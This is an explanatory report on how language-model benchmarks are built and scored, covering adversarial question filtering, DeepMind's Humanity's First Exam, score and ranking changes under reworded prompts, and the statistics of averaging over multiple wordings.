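When models score near the top of a benchmark, its makers often find harder questions by testing candidates on existing models and keeping the ones those models get wrong. Unlike item response theory (IRT), this method usually leaves no record of how hard the kept questions are compared with the discarded ones.

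Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions, and models A and B each answer 900 of them correctly. The benchmark's makers keep only the 100 that A got wrong. If both models give the same answers again, A scores 0%, and B's score depends on how many of those 100 questions it also got wrong. If B got 50 of them wrong, it scores 50%. The models' scores on the new benchmark then differ by 50 points, although both scored 90% on the full pool.

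Chance also affects the score, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Some of the 100 questions will be ones that A usually gets right but happened to miss. If the makers test A again, it will probably score above zero without having improved.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of filtering model matters, using 18 language models and four sets of questions. Two sets asked how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first, and two tested common sense. A filtering model converted each question into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers tried to predict the answer from those numbers. The procedure removed the questions that most classifiers got right. Phang and colleagues repeated it with each of the 18 models as the filter and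 tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

Stronger filters generally lowered the scores of all models. On MNLI, one of the sentence sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank, and the order of the models varied greatly with the choice of filter.

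Filtering also hurt the model used to filter the questions more than it hurt the others. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Phang and colleagues trained the filtering copy and the tested copy of each model separately, so the penalty came from what the two copies had in common, not from keeping the exact questions that the tested copy had missed.

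Their filters also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. A benchmark made this way can therefore look hard partly because it contains more bad questions. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several models might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but it would not solve the problem of bad questions.

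They found similar signs in ANLI, a benchmark whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. This evidence is weaker because only two of the models they tested had been the writers' targets. All the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained separately for each task, so the size of the penalty could be quite different for a modern chatbot.

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known recent benchmark that selected questions because AI models failed them. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2,500 expert-level questions as a response to models passing 90% on benchmarks such as MMLU. The best score at launch was 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, and Google's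 Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%.

The 8.3% is a poor guide to how often o1 failed on expert questions in general, because the organisers had already removed the ones that leading models could answer. The later rise is also hard to interpret, because newer models are better but also don't make all the same mistakes as the models used to filter the questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

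### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark with the opposite aim. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether models can answer elementary questions correctly every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

They collected mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, and used them to list basic skills, such as counting objects and following formatting rules. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested one skill. A seed had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

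The seed also had to draw a wrong answer from at least one of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model tried the seed four times, and one error in the 20 answers was enough. Because the models did not all have to fail, this filter was much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with a seed and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families combine text with images and 57 use text alone. DeepMind published 112 prompts and kept the other 432 private so developers can't train models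 on them.

The scoring uses two measures that treat repeated tries in opposite ways:

- pass@*k* is the chance that a model is right at least once in *k* tries
- pass^*k* is the chance that it is right in all *k* tries

If a model has a probability *p* of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.9 and four tries, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. With one try, both measures equal ordinary accuracy.

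The family versions count families instead of single prompts. For family pass^4, a model must answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading companies. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on one try and scored 100% on family pass@4, so none of them got any family wrong every time. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

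Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 right answers instead of one. If Astra's errors had fallen at random across all the prompts, a one-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given a family pass^4 of about 70%. The actual figure was much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. In the families it failed, about 29% of its answers were wrong on average, slightly more than the 25% expected if it had always missed just one of the four prompts.

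Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas reports that the largest groups of errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Since 58% of the prompts include an image, the overall score may understate how reliable a model is for someone who uses only text.

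The human results also need careful interpretation. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The top five models scored higher on one attempt, but their scores cover all the prompts, while the human score covers only the seeds. The human score also can't be compared with family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers.

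The filter limits what we can conclude from the failure rates, because it removed every question that the panel answered correctly 20 times out of 20. Probably a great many of the simple questions people ask are of this kind. The filter was still lenient. If each of the five panel models had a 95% chance of answering a seed correctly on each try, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so most such questions would pass the filter. At 99% reliability, 18% would pass.

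The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra fails on 7.6% of simple everyday tasks. They do show that the best models of November 2026 answer some elementary questions correctly only on some tries or in some versions. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents on the benchmarks GAIA and τ-bench, similarly found a substantial difference between pass@*k* and pass^*k* for every model it tested.

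Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Two of the panel models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models tend to repeat the mistakes of older ones from the same company, the filter would have slightly favoured OpenAI. Phang and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to suspect this, but it used a much harsher filter and much smaller models. DeepMind could check by recalculating the ranking without the seeds that only one company's models failed.

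To estimate an everyday failure rate, an evaluator would instead draw a random sample of the simple questions people ask, apply the filter, and test both the questions that pass and a sample of those rejected. If 10% of the questions passed and a model failed 8% of those but only 0.1% of the rejected ones, its overall failure rate would be 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.9%.

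## How much do scores and rankings change when questions are reworded?

Even if a benchmark has the right topics and a fair mix of difficulties, its wording can bias scores. To measure this bias, researchers reword the questions, keep the answer key and test the same models again. The change in score is a good estimate of the bias only if the new questions are as clear and as hard as the old ones and resemble the way people actually ask. Not every experiment meets these conditions.

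### How far scores fall

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of 52,935 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the science test ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. The answer options and their order stayed the same. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models, from the tiny bloom-560m to Mistral-Large, and counted each model's most probable first token as its answer, so the models could not reason before answering.

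They built 1,000 versions of each benchmark, each time picking one of the six wordings of each question at random. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original questions than on most of these versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size. Because MMLU has thousands of questions, a model gets nearly the same score on every random version, so it could score higher on the original than on most of them even if the difference were only half a point.

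The models averaged 54% on both the first and fifth sets of paraphrases. They averaged about 59% on the original questions, which suggests a drop of roughly 5 points, though the two averages don't cover exactly the same questions. Six models averaged only 24%, with almost identical scores on every benchmark, probably because they chose the same option number every time. If so, rewording couldn't lower their scores, and the average drop among the other models must have been a little larger.

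Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. Some of these changes were from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect the score.

Some of the drop may come from damaged questions. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. But HellaSwag's options are endings for the text, so a paraphrase that adds its own ending could make every option wrong. The researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. They argue that the paraphrases are sound partly on the grounds that the models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would have the same effect.

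Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, found a smaller effect. They tested 32 models using C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector), which rewords questions to an adjustable degree. Modest rewording lowered MMLU scores by an average of 2.75%, and over 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference. Larger and higher-scoring models tended to be more sensitive. Inger and colleagues suspect that these models depend more on the benchmark's particular phrasing, which could happen if they had memorised questions during training. Part of the pattern may simply be that low-scoring models have less room to fall. A model that scores 30% on a test with four options is already close to the 25% it would get by guessing.

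### New vocabulary and new sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes to vocabulary and sentence structure separately. They had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms to change the vocabulary. To change the structure, they used a program to find which grammatical changes were possible in each sentence, such as turning it from active to passive, and had Llama make one of them.

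They tested 23 models on MMLU, a sample of 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and AMEGA. In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer in a passage. In AMEGA, models answer open questions about medical cases, and an LLM judge gives up to 50 points per case.

| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
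| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an understanding of grammar. Their own example gives a reason to doubt this. The correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", but the version with synonyms changes it to "Ladder of necessities" and changes the wrong option "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". Llama had instructions to keep technical terms but replaced them here, so a student who had learned Maslow's theory might hesitate too.

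The 7.72-point loss is therefore probably due in part to some questions becoming harder or less clear, which is not wording bias. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues told Llama not to change the answer in the passage, and using synonyms lowered the score by only 0.7 points more than changing the sentence structure did.

On MMLU, larger models also lost more points than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is probably largely because the weakest models had few points to lose. The 18 models that scored above 60% on the original questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points when words were replaced with synonyms, while the smallest model, which scored 13.3%, lost nothing. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

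### Paraphrases compared with typos

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues compared paraphrases with many other changes to the prompt. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question: one with new vocabulary, one with new sentence structure and one with no restrictions. Three AI experts rated a sample of the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and how many points it moved after each change.

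| Model | Original | New vocabulary | New structure | Free paraphrase | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −4.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 | −9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | +1.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 | −7.1 |

In this experiment, changing the vocabulary lowered scores no more than changing the structure did, which supports the suspicion that the MMLU synonyms in the other experiment changed more than the wording. Most models lost less than a point with any kind of paraphrase, and Llama 3.1 70B improved. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier than the originals, because they use more standard language or because models do better on text written by models.

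GPT-5 is the exception, and its loss may have little to do with the particular words. Adding a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt, without changing the question, also lowered its score by about 4 points. The loss from its worst paraphrase also varied across benchmarks, with a plausible range for the average of 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on which benchmarks it includes.

Typos lowered every model's score in the table more than paraphrases did. But by default, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo, and few people make that many, so the drops are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary typing mistakes.

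Altered prompts can also make a model's answer fail without affecting its reasoning. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% when the prompt contained typos, split words and similar errors. The model copied the errors into its code, which then failed to run.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

A question can be hard in every version, or a model can get it right in some versions and wrong in others. Romanou and colleagues separate these two cases with a standard result from statistics. Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. Then, over all questions and all versions of the prompt,

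variance of *Y* = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance. Within-question variance reflects answers that switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes. The rest is variance between questions, which reflects difficulty, because the model gets some questions right more often than others.

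Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every version, 20 incorrectly in every version, and the other 20 correctly in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within each of the 20 unstable questions and zero within each of the other 80, so the average across all 100 is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

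The brittleness score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for the two commercial models. Among the benchmarks, it was above one half for MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and lower for the other four.

A high brittleness score can mean that there are few questions the model always gets wrong. If the model in the example improved and always answered the 20 hard questions correctly, its accuracy would be 0.9 and the total variance would fall to 0.09. The 20 unstable questions would be just as unstable as before, but the brittleness score would rise from 24% to 56%. Romanou and colleagues explain the high figures for MMLU and GPQA similarly.

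The score also depends on which changes the evaluator makes. Only three of the 15 kinds of change in Brittlebench were paraphrases, and the others included typos, missing words and rows of quotation marks. A harsher set would have raised every model's score. The score is an upper bound on the effect of the prompt, because that effect can't be separated from chance with only one run per version.

### Does rigid marking exaggerate the effect?

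A model can give the right answer in a form the marking program fails to recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 instruction templates on each of six benchmarks. For four open models, they marked the multiple-choice answers in two ways, by the probabilities the model gave the options and with an LLM judge that compared the model's written reply with the answer key.

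They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether different templates put the models in the same order. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of templates for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Marking by probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
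| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Automatic marking was more reliable on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the program could detect equivalent expressions and rank agreement was 0.96 with either method.

Accuracy also varied less across the templates with the judge. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with probability marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also say that accuracy under the judge varied by 17 points, but the two figures can't both be right, because 12 scores that span 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7, which would fit.

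This is strong evidence about templates, but Hua and colleagues did not reword the questions. Their templates changed features such as whether the options had letters or numbers, which can easily cause marking errors in a program that looks for particular labels. Rewording a question doesn't change the labels, so rigid marking explains large template effects better than it explains the 5-point drop that Lunardi and colleagues found, although first-token marking may have contributed to that drop too.

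Even with better marking, whether a model was right sometimes depended on the template. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 templates. The model was either always right or always wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions.

LLM judges can be sensitive to wording too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of the instructions for each of several judging tasks. They then measured how well each of five judge models' marks agreed across the five wordings, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with identical instructions, but averaged 0.40 across the reworded instructions. Human annotators who received the same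 rewordings reached 0.80.

When models judged whether an answer was correct, kappa averaged 0.47 but varied widely between models. It was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL.

Rewording the judge's instructions could also change which model appeared best. Subasic and colleagues had a judge mark four models with each wording and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For correctness on SQuAD, τ averaged only 0.18, but on one dialogue task it was 1.00, meaning the order never changed. These rankings used samples of 100 answers. If the four models were nearly tied on SQuAD, small changes in the marks could have reordered them.

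This only partly answers Hua and colleagues. The judges in *Prompt Lottery* rated correctness from 1 to 5, where the choice between a 4 and a 5 can be unclear, while Hua and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether a reply matched the key. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results, and human marks closely matched the judge's. But Hua and colleagues did not reword the judge's instructions. An LLM judge is probably reliable for short answers with a clear key, but much less reliable when it has to give a grade.

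### Why the studies disagree

Score drops on reworded questions range from almost nothing for Claude Opus 4.5 to nearly 8 points for the average model in the synonym test. The studies differ in who reworded the questions, how they marked the answers, which models they tested and whether those models could reason. No study varied all four separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

In all four paraphrase experiments, a language model reworded the questions, and the quality of its rewording affected the results. Rewording could make questions harder, as with the "Ladder of necessities", or possibly easier, as Llama 3.1's gains suggest. Both results are little evidence of how models would handle questions as people really phrase them.

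Marking may affect the results even within Brittlebench, where a program extracted the chosen option from each written reply. In the main results, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. The drop was only 2.8 points when Romanou and colleagues analysed the same three changes separately and left out questions for which the program could not find an answer. Failed extraction may not explain the whole difference, because the separate analysis may also give more weight to the benchmarks with the most questions.

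Reasoning helps by very different amounts. In that separate analysis, asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. When Lunardi and colleagues let their older models reason, accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and the answers became less consistent. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found a much larger benefit in tests that put irrelevant text in front of questions. Step-by-step reasoning cut the average change in GPT-4.1's accuracy on a question from 4.3 points to 1.3.

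Most of the models in the paraphrase experiments are much less capable than those of late 2026, and the tests often restricted the models' reasoning, so the results may overstate how sensitive a current model is to rewording in normal use. Humanity's First Exam includes models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its variants change objects and layout as well as wording, so it can't isolate the effect of wording.

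### Steady averages and unsteady answers

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change. For example, if a change to the prompt raises the chance of a correct answer on one question from 40% to 80% and lowers it on another from 80% to 40%, the average stays at 60%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such changes in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question, without rewording the question itself. For each question *i*, they calculated Δᵢ, the model's accuracy with the extra text minus its accuracy without it. They then calculated instability, which is the average absolute value of Δᵢ, and the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected 10% of questions.

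Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. Some differences would still arise by chance, so Zhang and colleagues estimated their size by comparing repeated answers to the unaltered questions, and subtracted it. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in average | Instability | Drop on worst 10% |
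|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's average accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy fell by about 16 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on others. Adding even ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect. Low reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but more reasoning did not remove the problem.

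The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' score changes was 0.00, and the questions where one model's scores fell most overlapped with another's only slightly more than expected by chance. Scores on questions that LLM judges had flagged as ambiguous or underspecified were no more likely to change than scores on the rest. Changes were somewhat larger on questions where the model's answers already varied without the extra text, but this variation did not predict whether the text would help or hurt.

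Rewording may well have a similar effect. Claude lost only 0.4 points when the questions were paraphrased, but this doesn't show that it gave the same answers, because gains on some questions could have offset losses on others. Those gains don't help someone who uses a model for one important question if the model gets that question wrong.

### Can rankings be trusted when scores cannot?

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmark rankings are more trustworthy than benchmark scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives evidence from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled images. Models that rank high on ImageNet also tend to rank high on other image datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main image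 models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

For reworded questions, the argument depends on how evenly the losses fall. Suppose model A leads model B by *L* points, and rewording costs them *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ points. The new lead is

*L* − (*d*ᴬ − *d*ᴮ)

A loss that both models share cancels out, however large it is. Only the difference between their losses can change the order.

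In the MMLU synonym test, scores fell sharply but by similar amounts across models, and the ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ between the original and reworded rankings was 0.98, so only about 1% of the pairs of models changed places. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six of their benchmarks. With 34 models, a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 of the 561 pairs swapped.

Rankings are less stable when rewording lowers some models' scores more than others. On Brittlebench's original questions, Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by 1.7 points, but it trailed by 1.5 when the sentence structure changed. GPT-5's lead over Llama 3.1 70B shrank from 9.3 points to 1.3. Across all the kinds of change, including typos and padding, a single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. For paraphrases alone, the average rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89,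 roughly the effect of two or three swaps between adjacent models in a ranking of six.

The high values of τ are also less reassuring than they seem, because they depend on which models are tested. Lunardi and colleagues' models had average scores ranging from 24% to 87%, and no plausible rewording would reverse a gap of 40 points. People usually have to choose between models with similar scores. On SQuAD, where many of the models had similar scores, changing the questions' sentence structure moved GPT-OSS-120b from 14th place to 9th, even though its score fell, because the scores of several other models fell further.

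Newer models can also swap ranks. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 point higher than GPT-5.5 without irrelevant text, but 1.4 points lower when the questions included it.

A ranking that stays the same when questions are reworded may still not apply to other tasks. The models in the ImageNot experiment all trained on the same data, whereas companies train language models on different data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that language model benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they aim to measure similar skills. A likely reason is that some models have had more preparation for a particular kind of test. The paper proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing it. Hardt's own work therefore suggests that rankings of released language models are less dependable than rankings of image models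 were.

Some decisions depend on the score itself as well as the ranking. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark to guide progress and using it to certify that a system is ready. A ranking may be enough for a researcher comparing two methods, but a hospital needs to know whether even the best model is accurate enough, which a ranking doesn't show.

Whether a model reaches a pass mark can depend on how the questions are worded. Of the 23 models Kostić and colleagues tested, eight scored at least 80% on the original MMLU questions, but only GPT-OSS-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B did so when the questions had a new sentence structure. The ranking of the models was almost unchanged (τ = 0.99).

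## What does averaging over many wordings correct?

If a model passes a benchmark with one wording of the questions and fails with another, the result depends on a fairly arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the benchmark. An evaluator can reduce that dependence by asking each question in several wordings and averaging the results. How much this helps depends on the quality of the wordings, and the average is less precise than one would expect from the number of answers.

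### Building and checking a paraphrase set

People or a language model can write the new wordings. A model is cheaper, but someone has to find its mistakes. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) built a large early collection this way. They reworded instruction templates rather than individual questions, but the procedure works for both.

GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrased existing templates, and also described each task and wrote new templates from the description. An annotator then read all of the roughly 5,000 resulting paraphrases. The annotator judged 90% correct on LMentry, which has simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and 84% correct on BIG-Bench Hard, which has harder reasoning tasks. A second annotator checked 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on more than 90%.

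About one paraphrase in eight was therefore faulty. Removing the faulty ones hardly changed how the models ranked, so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that checking by hand may be unnecessary. That may be true for rankings, but faulty paraphrases can still make scores too low without changing the order of the models. If a tenth of the paraphrases were so bad that no model could earn a point on them, a model that should score 70% would score 63%, and one that should score 60% would score 54%.

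A checker needs a definition of "the same question". Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is lost. They had GPT-5 apply this test to 2,400 altered questions, and only five failed. But the alterations were typos, deleted words, and words run together or split apart, so the low failure rate is weak evidence that paraphrases, which replace whole phrases, would also pass.

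The definition also allows changes in difficulty, as when a question about the planet closest to the Sun becomes one about the planet with the shortest year. An evaluator could catch such cases by giving each version to a separate group of people and comparing how many in each group answer correctly.

New templates should also be checked to see whether they produce answers in the expected form. In Messing's MMLU test, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. Marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

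Paraphrases can pass all these checks and still be unlike the questions people ask. Suppose a model would average 72% on paraphrases in the standard English typical of language models, but 66% on users' own wordings. Adding more paraphrases from the same source brings the measured average closer to 72% but leaves the 6-point bias. Using wordings written by people, or taken from real conversations, would help reduce it. But many real requests leave out necessary details, as the comparison of coding requests with SWE-bench showed, so they aren't paraphrases under the definition above.

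### Average, best or worst

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. They recommend the average over all templates to developers who are reporting how well a new model performs in general. Someone building an application around one fixed template should look at the best score, because they can choose the template that suits the model. For a product with many uses, they propose a combined score:

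combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

On an LMentry task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b, a small model from 2023, scored 0.74 with its best template but averaged 0.17 across templates. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A steadier model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.57. Falcon would be the better choice for a developer who could always use its best template, but much worse for a chatbot whose users write their own instructions.

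Luck easily inflates the best template's score. If 200 templates all had a true accuracy of 50%, and an evaluator tried each on a different 100 questions, the highest score would be about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the best-scoring template on new questions.

None of their summaries is a worst case. Romanou and colleagues mention a benchmark by Cao and others that does use the worst wording, on the grounds that it gives a lower bound on what a model can do. This suits uses where a single failure is costly, but the result depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. In the example used earlier to explain the brittleness score, a model always answered 60% of the questions correctly, never answered 20% correctly, and was right on half the wordings of the other 20%. If its results on different wordings of those unstable questions are independent, the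 expected scores are:

| Wordings per question | Average | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 70% | 60.6% | 79.4% |

The average is the only column that can be compared between studies with different numbers of wordings.

Quantiles are a less extreme alternative to the best and worst scores. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile for users with no such skill. Finding these quantiles for 100 templates would normally take 100 runs of the benchmark. Their method, PromptEval, estimates them from a small part of that work:

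1. A program picks pairs of templates and questions, so that every template and every question gets about the same number of tries.
2. It fits the item response theory formula to the results, with *a* fixed at 1 and templates in place of models, so *θ* is how well a template works.
3. It uses the formula to predict the results of the untested pairs, calculates a score for each template, and reads the quantiles from the 100 scores.

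On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of scores across wordings using about as many model answers as two ordinary runs. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, and estimating the extreme quantiles took more.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, a model's scores with its best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Some of that gap is probably chance, since each subject has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark. Still, evaluators have more reason to try several templates when they report a score for one subject than when they report only the overall score.

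PromptEval can't be applied directly to paraphrases of individual questions. A template has one *θ* because the same template is used with every question, whereas the third wording of one question usually has nothing in common with the third wording of another.

### How much precision do extra wordings add?

Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, drawn independently from the target domain, and the evaluator asks each in *m* wordings. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's average accuracy on question *i* over all the wordings the evaluator might have used. The result for one wording is *p*ᵢ plus a deviation that averages zero over those wordings.

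Two variances matter. V_question is the variance of *p*ᵢ between questions, and V_wording is the average variance of the deviations within a question. Averaging *m* independent deviations divides their variance by *m*, so the average result for one question has variance V_question + V_wording/*m*. Averaging over *n* questions divides that by *n*:

variance of the score = V_question/*n* + V_wording/(*nm*)

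More questions reduce both terms, but more wordings reduce only the second. In the example above, V_question is 0.16 and V_wording is 0.05. The standard error is the square root of the total:

| Design | Answers to mark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 wording each | 500 | 2.05 points |
| 500 questions, 5 wordings each | 2,500 | 1.84 points |
| 500 questions, unlimited wordings | unlimited | 1.79 points |
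| 2,500 questions, 1 wording each | 2,500 | 0.92 points |

Collecting five times as many answers reduces the error by a tenth if the extra answers come from rewording the same questions, and by more than half if they come from new questions.

Rewording can still be the better purchase, because a new question needs a checked answer and a paraphrase inherits one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the most efficient number of repeated runs for a fixed budget, and the same algebra works for wordings. If a new question costs *c*_q and each wording costs *c*_w, including the cost of running the model on it, the best number of wordings per question is

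*m* = √((V_wording × *c*_q) / (V_question × *c*_w))

With the variances above, the best number of wordings per question is 5.6 if a question costs 100 times as much as a wording, and 1.8 if it costs 10 times as much. If they cost the same, one wording per question is best.

### One set of answers, two margins of error

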